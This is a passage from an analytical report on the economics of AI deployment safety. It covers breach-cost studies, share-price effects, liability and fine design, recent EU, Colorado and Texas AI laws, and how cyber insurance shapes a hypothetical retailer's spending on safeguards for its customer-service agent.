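Other biases work in the opposite direction. The spending series isn't adjusted for falling prices, so it understates the growth in companies' use of AI. The disclosures include harm that OpenAI and Anthropic prevented, such as content they removed, which inflates the number of incidents. Trout and colleagues call the incident data "a very noisy signal" and conclude only that use is growing much faster than incidents, which is appropriately cautious given three yearly data points.

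The index is an even weaker guide for deployers. Many of the lawsuits concern copyright, and the series leaves out cases about self-driving cars, facial recognition and hiring software unless they also involve generative AI. A crash like Uber's or a false accusation like Rite Aid's would not count. Companies also keep most internal failures private to protect their reputations. The index counts a wrong refund the same as a death, although Trout and colleagues believe the worst incidents are becoming more severe.

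A retailer deciding whether to buy a filter would need to compare incidents per conversation at companies that have the filter with those at similar companies that don't. The index can't provide this comparison because neither the incident data nor the usage data includes which safety measures each deployer had.

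## What failures cost companies

A retailer needs to know what each of its agent's failures costs, as well as how often they happen. Companies rarely publish what an AI error cost them, so most of the evidence comes from data breaches, a related problem. Estimates of the cost of a typical breach differ by a factor of more than ten, partly because researchers define "typical" differently.

### IBM's study of breached organisations

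The best-known figure comes from a yearly study that the Ponemon Institute conducts for IBM. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, based on 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 63% of the cost came from lost business and from detecting and escalating the breach.

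In the IBM study, researchers chose organisations by judgement, not at random, and extrapolated the costs instead of taking them from financial records (ComplexDiscovery, *Policy without control*, 2026). IBM also sells the kinds of security products that the findings favour. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the study covers only breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records, which leaves out the smallest and the largest.

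Few of these organisations had their use of AI under control. 35% had no AI governance policy and another 33% were still writing one, so 68% had none in place, up from 63% a year earlier. Five of the six governance measures that the study covered in both years were less common in 2026:

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval process for new AI systems | 45% | 38% |
| AI governance technology | 39% | 33% |
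| AI governance framework | 39% | 33% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Adversarial testing | 22% | 25% |

This doesn't show that any company cut its safety measures, because each edition studies different companies. The two columns may also be percentages of different groups. IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) gives the 34% for audits as a share of organisations that had an AI policy. 37% had one, so about 13% of all the organisations would have had both a policy and regular audits. If the 2026 figure covers every organisation, audits may have become more common. The other rows may have the same problem.

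### Why the 92% figure doesn't measure the effect of controls

In 2026, 21% of the organisations had a breach of an AI model or application. Of these, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI, such as permissions that depend on a person's role, down from 97% in 2025. These figures can't show whether missing controls make a breach more likely unless we also know how common the controls are at companies that had no AI breach.

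IBM also reports that 40% of all 602 organisations used access controls on AI models and data. If only 8% of those with an AI breach had such controls, about 49% of the rest must have had them. This gap isn't good evidence that access controls have a large benefit, because the two figures probably measure different things. The 8% is what remains after IBM counts the 92% without *proper* controls, and a company that has just had an AI breach will tend to judge its controls improper, whatever it had in place.

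The comparison group also includes only companies that had some other kind of breach, so the study excludes any company whose controls kept all attackers out. Suppose banks use AI access controls more than other companies and also attract more attacks unrelated to AI. Banks would then be overrepresented in the comparison group, and the controls would seem to protect AI even if they did nothing. To measure the controls' effect, researchers would have to record companies' controls before any breach and then count breaches over the following years.

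Breaches cost an average of $4 million at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security work, compared with $5.93 million at those that used none. ComplexDiscovery points out that the study doesn't control for how mature a company's security programme is, so good management could explain the difference, as it could in EY's survey.

### Spending after a breach

In the 2025 edition of IBM's report, only 49% of breached organisations planned to invest in security afterwards, down from 63% in 2024. IBM's figures don't show why the others had no such plans. Some may have considered the loss too small to act on, and others may have spent the available money on the breach itself. Others may have had no reason to change their budgets. In the Gordon–Loeb model, a breach changes the best budget only if the company learns something new about its risk, and a company that expects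 a breach every ten years learns little from having one.

The share of organisations planning to spend more after their breach also rose from its earlier low, to 64% in 2026. IBM contrasts this with 85% in a follow-up survey, which asked about spending plans after organisations had learned how well the newest AI models can hack. However, the 85% covers only the 356 of 456 respondents that had heard of these models. If none of the others planned to spend more, the share of all respondents would be 66%, close to the 64% measured after breaches.

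### Mean and median losses

Sasha Romanosky of the research organisation RAND estimated much smaller losses than IBM did. He used a private dataset of 12,000 cyber incidents compiled by Advisen, which supplies loss data to insurers. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) reports that a typical breach cost about $200,000 and that most incidents cost the company less than 0.4% of its annual revenue. By contrast, a 2014 Ponemon report put the cost of a breach at $3.5 million (Insurance Journal, 2016).

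Much of the gap comes from the choice of average. Suppose ten companies each have a breach, and nine of the breaches cost $200,000 each while the tenth costs $48.1 million. The median, the middle value when the losses are in order, is $200,000. The mean, the total divided by ten, is $4.99 million.

Romanosky's own data are skewed in this way. *Cost of a Cyber Incident* (2020), a review by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reports a median cost of $170,000 and a mean of $5.87 million for 602 data breaches in his dataset (by coincidence, the same number as in IBM's study). His mean is higher than IBM's.

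CISA prefers the median because a few extreme events dominate the mean. Those events make the mean hard to estimate, but it is still the right starting point for an expected loss. In the example, the largest breach accounts for 96% of the money lost, so a finance chief who budgeted from the median would leave out nearly all of the losses. The largest breach matters less to a company that couldn't pay for all of it. If that company had $8 million in assets, its own mean loss would be $980,000.

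The studies also count different costs. CISA calculates that Ponemon's 2017 US average falls from $7.35 million to $3.32 million without opportunity costs, which include lost business. A company deciding on a safety measure should count the profit it loses when customers leave, even though much of that profit goes to rivals.

Even very large breaches can cost little compared with a company's revenue. Eight of the 12 large incidents CISA examined cost about 0.5% of annual revenue or less. Target's 2013 breach cost $292 million, or 0.41% of revenue, while theft and paperwork errors cost US retailers at least 1.38% of sales every year. Others cost more, such as Yahoo's 2014 breach at 7.6%. CISA also notes that costs can build up for years, so early totals may be too low.

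Romanosky concluded that companies lack a strong incentive to invest more in security, and that they may already be doing the right thing because their losses are in line with their other costs. That follows only if companies bear most of the total losses. *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2016), objected that other people often bear substantial additional costs, and called this a market failure. Romanosky's small loss figures are consistent with both views because his dataset measures companies' losses, not their customers'.

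### Newer loss data

Losses have grown since Romanosky's study. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses a later version of the same dataset, which now holds over 150,000 incidents. For 2015 to 2024, the median loss was $603,000 and the mean was $14 million. The estimated inflation-adjusted median rose from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024. As a share of revenue, it rose from 0.08% to 0.65%. The 2024 share is higher than Romanosky's 0.4% but still a small part of a company's costs.

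Losses don't grow in proportion to the size of the company:

| Company's annual revenue | Median loss | Loss exceeded in 5% of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $100 million | $357,000 | $9.1 million |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $467,000 | $12.3 million |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $1.8 million | $61.8 million |
| More than $10 billion | $2.2 million | $266.2 million |

For a company with $50 million in revenue, the median incident costs 0.7% of revenue, and one incident in 20 costs at least 18%. For a company with $20 billion, the figures are 0.01% and 1.3%. The larger company can afford far more protection, but its typical loss is too small to give it much financial reason to buy any.

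The type of incident affects the loss even more. By 2024, the median loss was $3.2 million for ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's data and demand payment, and $6,900 for accidental disclosure and misuse by insiders. The AI error that most resembles a data breach, an agent sending one customer's details to another, is an accidental disclosure, so it falls in the group with the lowest median loss. The mean loss in that group is much higher, at least $160,000, because one incident in ten costs at least $1.6 million. A retailer that looked only at the median would be unlikely to pay for a filter to prevent the error.

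These figures are biased in both directions. Cyentia relies on public records, which tend to cover direct costs such as lawsuits and incident response but often miss lost reputation, so the figures can be too low. They can also be too high, because public records rarely include the costs of cheap incidents. CISA lists costs for only 921 incidents in Romanosky's dataset, about 8% of the total, and these probably exclude the cheapest ones.

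Cyentia also estimates that a typical company has a 9.3% chance of a significant incident within a year. With the median loss of $603,000, the expected loss is $56,000 a year, and with the mean of $14 million it is $1.3 million. (The mean suits only companies whose risks resemble those of the whole dataset, since very large companies account for many of the largest losses.)

In IBM's study, good identity and access management was associated with breach costs $225,622 lower. Even if the controls caused the whole difference, a company with the same 9.3% yearly risk of a breach would save an average of only about $21,000 a year through cheaper breaches. To justify a price much higher than that, the controls would also have to prevent breaches.

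### What happens to the share price

Records of direct costs can miss customers who leave gradually and lawsuits that last for years. Investors try to anticipate these losses, so researchers also look at share prices. An event study estimates how a company's shares normally move with the market and compares this with how they move around the day of the news. If shares that normally match the market fall by 0.3% when it rises by 1%, the abnormal return is −1.3%.

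In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues studied incidents that made the news between 2012 and 2022. The average abnormal return was −0.89%, which is highly significant in an ordinary statistical test. But such a test overstates the evidence, because share prices swing more than usual around such news. The affected companies also tend to be similar, so their shares move together and provide less evidence than unrelated companies would. After correcting for both problems, Maréchal and colleagues could no longer distinguish the average effect from zero.

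Some groups showed larger effects. Data breaches lowered share prices by 1.3%, an average of $1.9 billion per company, and incidents at health companies lowered them by 5.2%. The $1.9 billion is about 380 times IBM's average breach cost. Investors may expect losses that studies like IBM's don't include, but the figure also reflects the size of the companies. A 1.3% drop worth $1.9 billion implies companies worth around $146 billion, and the shares of such a company can easily move by 1% on an ordinary day.

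Maréchal and colleagues review earlier studies with conflicting findings on how long the effect on share prices lasts. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2011) found a significant fall over the three days around the news, and Johnson, Kang and Lawson (2017) put the average fall after data breaches at 0.37%. Tosun (2021) found a significant effect only on the day after the announcement. Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018) found shares 3.5% lower after a year, but many other events can affect a company in that time. If a company's annual return typically differs from the market's by 30 percentage points, the average return of 100 independent companies would typically differ by about three points through chance alone.

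In its review, CISA concludes that share prices seem to return to their earlier level in the long run after a breach, but it warns that the studies follow only a handful of large companies and lack a control group. A breach may also result from bad management that would have lowered the share price anyway.

Fewer studies examine AI incidents. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures had a stronger effect than older ones. Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. That order fits the hospital surveys, in which hospitals tested their models for accuracy more often than for bias.

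*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a far larger estimate, an average abnormal return of −21%. The sample was five US companies, so a single collapse could produce most of the result. For example, an 80% fall at one company and an average fall of 6% at the other four would give about the same average. The five also had a higher risk of bankruptcy than companies without AI incidents, and weak companies may be more prone to such failures and more vulnerable to bad news.

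### Which losses return to the deployer

Companies listed in the US must disclose risks a reasonable investor would consider important, so their filings are another way to see which harms matter to investors. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used AI models to sort incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, and checked samples by hand. They then looked at 1,901 AI incidents for which the company had filed reports both before and after the incident.

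The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information or democratic processes. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident.

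Disclosure is an imperfect measure of who pays. A company may mention a risk in one general sentence that takes its lawyers no effort, and may leave out another that later proves expensive. The sample also includes both providers and deployers. But the gap between 67% and 2% is too wide for these problems to explain easily, and it is consistent with the order Song and colleagues found in share prices.

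Where no lawsuit or fine shifts them, the losses probably fall roughly as follows:

| Loss | Who mostly bears it |
|---|---|
| Investigation, repairs and downtime | The deployer |
| Refunds paid to fraudsters | The deployer |
| Profit from customers who leave | The deployer, while its rivals gain |
| Wrong terms that a customer never disputes | The customer |
| Time and money lost after a data leak | The people whose data leaked |
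| Biased decisions | The groups they disadvantage |
| Damage to public information | The public |

The deployer may also pass some of its losses on to its customers. In IBM's 2025 study, nearly half of the organisations planned to raise prices because of their breach. A company with strong competitors would struggle to do this, because the breach is a past expense that its rivals don't share, and higher prices would drive customers away. A company with few competitors could have charged more even before the breach, so some of these organisations may have intended to raise prices anyway.

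No study cited here measures what customers lost. Target's breach cost the company about $4 for each of the 70 million people affected. If one in ten of those people spent an hour dealing with the breach, and an hour of their time is worth $20, together they lost another $140 million, almost half as much as the company did.

A company therefore bears a larger share of the losses from some kinds of error than from others, and its safety spending will tend to go where its share is larger. Suppose the retailer with an expected loss of $800,000 bears all of the $200,000 that comes from fraudulent refunds, but only 20% of the $400,000 from wrong terms and 20% of the $200,000 from leaked addresses. Its overall share is still 40%. If $60,000 buys either a check that halves the fraud or one that halves the wrong terms, the retailer will buy only the fraud check, which saves it $100,000. The other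 check would prevent $200,000 of harm, twice as much, but would save the retailer only $40,000, less than the check costs.

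## Liability, fines and legal duties

The retailer skips the check for wrong terms because its customers bear most of the harm the check would prevent. Lawmakers can make the retailer pay for that harm or fine it for skipping the check.

### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, the retailer bears the whole expected loss, so it chooses the budget that is best for everyone. It spends about $196,000 on safety and expects to pay $346,000 for the remaining losses.

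If courts applying a negligence rule treat the $250,000 package as due care, a retailer that buys it owes other people nothing but still bears its own 40% of the remaining $300,000, for a total cost of $370,000 a year. Without the package, the retailer is liable for everything, and its total cost rises to at least $543,000, even with the strict-liability budget.

This assumes that every victim gets paid. A customer who loses $20 rarely sues, and a job applicant may never learn that software rejected them. The table shows what the retailer spends when victims recover only part of their losses.

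| Part of their losses that victims recover | Safety budget under strict liability | Safety budget under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $196,000 | $250,000 |
| 50% | $140,000 | $250,000 |
| 30% | $114,000 | $250,000 |
| 10% | $85,000 | $85,000 |
| 0% | $69,000 | $69,000 |

Under strict liability, the budget shrinks steadily as fewer victims claim. Under negligence, the retailer keeps the whole package as long as victims recover at least 27% of their losses, because the package frees it from all their claims. Below 27%, it ignores the standard. The calculation makes negligence look slightly better than it is, because it assumes that victims can prove the package was missing and that a careless retailer pays for all the harm, not just the part the package would have prevented.

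Negligence also depends on courts choosing the right standard. Setting it slightly too high adds little cost. With the package, safeguards and remaining harm cost society $550,000, only $7,000 more than with the best budget. But the retailer would obey any standard up to about $465,000, and at that level society would pay $117,000 more than necessary. Strict liability doesn't require courts to choose a standard, but they do have to put a dollar value on the harm, which is difficult for a leaked address or a biased ranking.

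The two rules also affect which agents the retailer keeps in use. Strict liability makes it count the full $543,000. Under negligence it counts only $370,000, so it would run an agent that brings in $450,000 even though that agent costs society $550,000.

### How large a fine has to be

A regulator can fine the retailer for lacking the package before the agent has harmed anyone. At a 40% share, the package costs the retailer $50,000 a year more than it saves, so a fine changes the decision if

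fine × yearly probability of having to pay it > $50,000.

A $500,000 fine has an expected cost of $50,000 if the probability of incurring it is 10%. A penalty of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 over a full year, so its expected cost reaches $50,000 at a probability of about 9%.

These figures compare the package with no safety spending. A retailer that can choose its budget would otherwise spend $69,000 on safety, for a total cost of $288,000. With the package, its total cost is $370,000, which is $82,000 more. Under this comparison, the necessary probabilities rise to 16% and 15%.

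Doubling the fine has the same effect on this calculation as doubling the probability of being fined, as long as the company can pay. In practice, the problem is often that companies are unlikely to be fined, as with New York's bias audits.

Some laws also give companies a cure period, which is time to correct a violation before the regulator can seek a penalty. If the retailer can avoid the fine by buying the package within 60 days of a notice, its expected fine is zero regardless of the fine's size, and it saves $82,000 a year until the notice comes. A cure period is reasonable for companies that break a rule by mistake, but it also lets companies that break the rule deliberately wait for a notice without risking a fine.

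### What breach-notification laws achieved

Notification laws require companies to tell people when their personal data has leaked. California enacted the first in the US in 2002, and the other states followed. These laws can reduce harm because people who know about a leak can protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit reports, and because companies may take more care with data to avoid the cost and embarrassment of a notice.

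The cost of the notices could change the retailer's decision. Suppose its only risk is a $20 million leak, and the package cuts the yearly chance from 4% to 1.5%. If each leak also cost the retailer $2 million in letters, call centres and credit monitoring, or $2 for each of a million customers, the package would save it another $50,000 a year, enough to cover the rest of the package's cost.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Because states adopted the laws at different times, the researchers could compare changes in states that had just adopted one with changes in states that hadn't. They used victims' reports to the FTC from all 50 states between 2002 and 2009, grouped by half-year, and controlled for permanent differences between states,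 national trends, and local income and unemployment. A working version of the study gives 5.7%.

The laws may have reduced identity theft from breaches by more than 6.1%. The FTC's reports cover identity theft from every source, including stolen wallets, and by the study's estimate companies' breaches cause no more than 35% of it. If the 6.1% is a fraction of all reports, the laws prevented at least 17% of the thefts that breaches cause. People who receive a notice may also be more likely to report a theft, which would hide part of the benefit. Romanosky and colleagues found no link between a state's level of identity theft and how early or quickly it adopted a law, which lessens the concern that states with a growing problem acted first.

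Identity theft may have fallen because customers protected themselves, rather than because companies became more careful. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports that companies had significantly fewer breaches after the notification laws took effect, but another comparison of the states found no fall in the number or size of breaches. Breach counts are a poor measure of how careful companies were, because companies could keep most breaches secret until a law required disclosure.

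Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring safety work directly. Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, collected data on when 213,810 companies updated their web servers in the years around California's law, so companies covered by the law can be compared with those that weren't. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* finds that companies invested more in security if their state had a stricter law or they faced a higher risk of a breach. It also finds that insiders made larger profits from selling their companies' shares after the laws, mainly at high-risk companies and at those that hadn't raised their investment.

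*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) finds no evidence that sales at the US home-improvement chain Home Depot fell after it disclosed a large breach. This suggests that the direct costs of a breach notice may give companies more reason to invest in security than the fear of losing customers does, though the study covers only one company, whose customers may have had few other shops nearby.

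The details of a law probably matter too. Kesari (2024) compares identity-theft reports across states since 2000 and concludes that the success of notification laws depends on how legislators design them. States differ, for example, in the penalty for failing to notify. When Romanosky and colleagues wrote, Arizona and Arkansas capped it at $10,000, which couldn't close a $50,000 gap even if the state caught every violation. Florida capped it at $500,000, which could close the gap if the state caught 10% of violations.

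Notification laws generally don't apply when an agent quotes the wrong refund terms. Extending them to such errors would let customers know that the retailer owes them money. If customers then recovered 30% of their losses instead of 10%, the retailer in the table above would buy the package under a negligence rule.

### Safe harbours and privacy fines

A safe harbour instead reduces liability for companies that follow a recognised standard. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if they had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a framework such as that of NIST, the US standards institute. Larry Clinton, head of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, wants a similar safe harbour for companies that develop or deploy AI and adopt recognised standards for security and adversarial testing. He calls liability protection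 the strongest lever on behaviour, but this is advocacy rather than evidence, since his members would benefit from it.

The effect of a safe harbour depends on what its standard requires. Suppose victims would otherwise recover all their losses. If the standard requires the $250,000 package, the retailer faces the same choice as under negligence and buys it. But if the retailer can meet the standard with documents that prevent nothing, it spends $60,000 on them and $69,000 on real safety, because its total cost is then $348,000 instead of $370,000 with the package. The remaining harm is $548,000, compared with $346,000 under strict liability, so a weak safe harbour can leave the public worse off than having none.

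The defence is also worth no more than the liability it removes. If victims recover only 10% of their losses, it is worth about $32,000 a year to the retailer, which wouldn't pay for the documents, let alone the package.

No study cited here measures whether Ohio's law led companies to take more care. Utah and Connecticut passed related laws in 2021, so researchers could compare security spending in these states with spending elsewhere, as they did for notification laws. They would also need to record breaches and payments to victims, because a safe harbour could lead companies to spend more on documents while victims receive less compensation.

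The effect of privacy fines on safety spending is similarly uncertain. The EU's data-protection law allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Comparing a company's spending before and after a fine is weak evidence of the fine's effect, because regulators often impose fines after a breach, and a breach can raise spending by itself. The comparison also misses companies that took more care because a competitor was fined. A better study would follow all the companies in an industry after its regulator began to impose large fines, and compare them with companies in the same industry in countries without such fines.

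### What deployers must do as of December 2026

Legislators have recently postponed or weakened several duties for deployers. The table compares the three laws.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Colorado | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 December 2027 for most uses | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
| Main content for companies | Human oversight, monitoring, logs, incident reports | Notice, explanation, human review, records | Bans on certain intentional harms |
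| Cure period | None in the article on fines | 60 days in most cases, until 2030 | 60 days |

The EU's main duties cover high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, so they probably wouldn't apply to the retailer's refund agent. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. They must keep its logs for at least six months, and they must stop using it and alert the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Deployers must also tell workers and others affected by the system's decisions that it is in use. Article 26 doesn't require deployers to test the system themselves.

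These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. According to its preamble, the date was moved because technical standards were late and keeping the original date risked raising costs significantly.

It also exempts systems already in use by the new dates unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that puts a hiring tool into service in November 2027 can avoid the duties as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This rewards an early launch and could discourage a redesign that would make the tool safer.

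Some EU rules for deployers already apply. Deployers must help their staff learn about AI, although under the amended text they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned using AI to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Another change makes safety work easier by letting deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias where no other data would do. They must protect the data with strict safeguards, and the rule doesn't require them to look for bias.

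The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 99* sets a maximum fine for breaches of Article 26 of €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies. If a duty costs a large company €50,000 more than it saves, about a 0.3% chance of a €15 million fine would offset the difference. A small company with €10 million in revenue faces a fine of at most €300,000, so offsetting the same difference would take about a 17% chance of the maximum fine. Actual fines may be far below the maximum, and authorities may take into account the losses a company avoided by breaking the rules.

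Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement to carry out impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains the remaining duties. It covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care or essential public services. A deployer must tell people that it uses such software. If the decision goes against them, the deployer must explain the software's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a person who can overturn the result. It must also keep records for three years. The law does not cover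 the retailer's refund agent, and it exempts most hospitals' clinical uses from these duties.

Only the attorney general can enforce them. The cure period doesn't protect companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly, which removes much of the opportunity to delay compliance without risking a penalty. However, the chance of an investigation may be small because the legislature budgeted for only 0.4 of an additional post, enough for about 20 investigations a year at 40 hours each. If 5,000 companies used covered software, each would have a 0.4% chance of being investigated in a given year, and a penalty would have to be $12.5 million for its expected value to close a $50,000 gap.

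Colorado's existing discrimination laws may have more influence on safety spending. The new act confirms that developers and deployers can both be liable under those laws, in proportion to their fault, and that complying with the act is no defence. It also voids most contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

A lawsuit by the AI developer xAI could delay Colorado's AI law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). LawFuel reports that a court has suspended enforcement until 14 days after it rules on a request that xAI will file once the state has finished its detailed rules.

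The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* bans, among other things, using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm or crime. A worse result for one group isn't enough to prove intent to discriminate. The fine is $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation that a company can't cure, and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continuing one. Even the lowest daily fine adds up to $730,000 over a year, and a 7% chance of paying that would close a $50,000 gap. But a company that skips a filter to save money usually doesn't intend the harm, so the act gives it little reason to buy one.

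The act has a defence that rewards safety work. A company isn't liable if it discovers its violation through testing, including adversarial testing, or through feedback from others. Discovering the violation through an internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. Following a framework is not a complete defence on its own. The incentive is small because the liability is small. If a company has a 1% chance a year of a $200,000 penalty, removing that risk is worth $2,000 a year, slightly less than the price of a 300-case test.

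### Costs and side effects of legal duties

Companies can satisfy many duties only on paper. A deployer could meet a duty of human review by employing someone who approves everything the software recommends. Colorado tries to prevent this by requiring reviewers to have training, consider the primary evidence and not defer to the software by default. A regulator could test reviewers by adding known errors to their cases and counting how many they catch. That would cost more than reading a policy document, but it would measure whether human review catches the software's mistakes, as the law intends.

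Fixed costs make legal duties especially expensive for small companies. If notices and records cost $40,000 a year, they add $4 per decision for a company that makes 10,000 decisions a year, but less than half a cent for one that makes ten million. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry feared the 2024 law would drive companies out of the state.

Lower fines for small companies, as in the EU, reduce the penalty for breaking the law but not the cost of complying with it. Clinton instead proposes grants and tax incentives, which would reduce that cost. Providers can also do some of the compliance work once for all their customers. Colorado requires developers to tell deployers about a system's limits and how to monitor it. Laufer and colleagues found that weak rules can backfire when every duty falls on the deployer, and Colorado's requirement at least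 avoids that.

Legal duties may also keep useful systems off the market. If the law requires the package, the agent costs the retailer $370,000 a year instead of $288,000, so the retailer drops any agent that brings in between $288,000 and $370,000. If nobody else benefits from such an agent, dropping it is a gain for society, because its safeguards and harm cost society at least $543,000. But suppose an agent brings in $350,000 and also saves customers $250,000 worth of time. Its benefits of $600,000 exceed the $550,000 it costs society with the package, but the retailer still drops it. If the law required the best budget of $196,000, the agent would cost the retailer $335,000 and stay in use. A slightly too strict standard can therefore do much more damage than its direct cost suggests.

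Liability can also discourage companies from looking for problems, because a test report that reveals a flaw is useful evidence for anyone who sues. Without the package, $329,000 of the retailer's remaining expected loss falls on others. If the retailer left the flaw in place and the report raised the share that victims recover from 10% to 20%, the retailer would pay them about $33,000 more a year. That is more than the $21,000 price of a test that can rule out an error rate above 0.1%.

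Strict liability reduces this problem because the company owes the same amount whether or not it knew about the flaw, although a report can still help victims prove what caused their loss. Texas protects companies that discover violations by testing, and EU authorities can consider whether a company reported its own violation when setting a fine. Duties to keep logs and records make it harder to destroy evidence, but neither the EU's Article 26 nor Colorado's new law requires a deployer to run the tests that would reveal most about its system.

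## Insurance, certification and customer requirements

An insurer or a large customer can require a deployer to test its agent even where the law doesn't. The insurer can charge a lower premium if the deployer takes precautions, and the customer can refuse to sign a contract unless it does. Both arrangements depend on the insurer or customer being able to tell what the deployer has actually done.

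### What a premium discount can do

The $250,000 package leaves the retailer $50,000 a year worse off, so a $60,000 discount on its insurance premium would make the package worth buying. (If the retailer could choose any budget, the discount would have to exceed $82,000.) An insurer can afford the $60,000 discount only if the package reduces claims by at least that much. Suppose the retailer has a liability policy, which pays people the retailer harms, and these people recover 20% of their losses. The package prevents $300,000 a year of harm to others, so it saves the insurer $60,000 in claims, just enough to cover the discount.

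However, the discount only restores an incentive that insurance removed. Without insurance, the retailer would pay those claims itself, and the package would save it the same $60,000. Once the insurer pays, the retailer loses that reason to buy the package. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will pay for the loss.

Insuring the retailer's own losses can also remove its incentive to spend on safety. If victims recover nothing and a policy covers the retailer's entire 40% share for a flat premium, no safety measure saves the retailer money, so it spends nothing. If the insurer could instead observe every safeguard and always charge the expected cost of claims, the retailer would spend about $69,000, the same as without insurance. Even then, the premium would give the retailer no reason to prevent harm to others, because that harm never becomes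 a claim.

Trout and colleagues, who built the index comparing AI incidents with usage, cite an estimate that cyber insurance covers only 28% of an insured company's losses in the average breach. Even 28% cover at a flat premium would cut the retailer's best budget from $69,000 to about $36,000.

Insurance can improve on what a company would do alone if the company misjudges its risk. If the retailer's only risk is the rare $20 million leak, it may never see the package's benefit, but a risk-based premium would fall by $200,000 in the first year, which would show up in the budget. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers can reduce harm only by correcting a distortion, such as overconfidence or a company's inability to pay for the damage it causes. Companies that can't pay usually buy insurance only if the law requires it.

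Discounts in practice are probably too small to pay for the package. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (Panda, Woods and colleagues, 2019) reports that cyber insurers took up to 25% off the premium for good security. At that rate, a $60,000 discount requires a $240,000 premium. According to Trout, cyber premiums are typically between 0.05% and 0.5% of the policy limit, the most the insurer will pay. Even at 0.5%, the retailer would need a $48 million policy to get that discount. A $5 million policy would cost at most $25,000, with a discount of at most $6,250. That would pay for a 300-case test but not for much human review.

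### What cyber insurers required

An insurer can also refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular control. The best-known example is multi-factor authentication, which cyber insurers came to treat as a minimum requirement. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers competing for customers had too little leverage to insist on it earlier, when requiring it might have lessened the surge in ransomware in 2020 and 2021.

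Multifactor authentication works very well. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts at Microsoft, their employer. They estimated that attackers compromised 1.0071% of accounts without it during the study period and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a 99.2% reduction. Some of this difference could reflect better management at the organisations that used it. But the team also examined 7,861 protected accounts that attackers had tried to enter with the correct password, and the second login step stopped 98.6% of those attacks. Better management can't explain that result, because without the second step the password would have let the attackers in.

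It is harder to tell whether insurance reduced losses overall. Insurers track the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. This ratio rose sharply for US cyber insurers in 2020 and 2021 and later returned to its earlier level, but insurers had raised premiums in the meantime. If claims stay at $40 million while premiums rise from $60 million to $100 million, the ratio falls from 67% to 40% even if no company's security has improved.

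Trout and colleagues also note that the quarter of insurers with the lowest loss ratios do far better than the market average, which they attribute partly to required controls and advice to customers. But any group chosen for its low loss ratios will beat the average, even if the differences between insurers are entirely due to luck. It would be more informative to know whether the same insurers stay at the top each year, and whether they demand the most from their customers.

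A German survey that Trout and colleagues cite comes closer to measuring harm. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70% at insured businesses and by 250% across the economy. Insurers may have helped limit losses, but they also turn away some of the riskiest companies, and careful companies may be more likely to buy insurance.

### Why insurers struggled to learn which controls work

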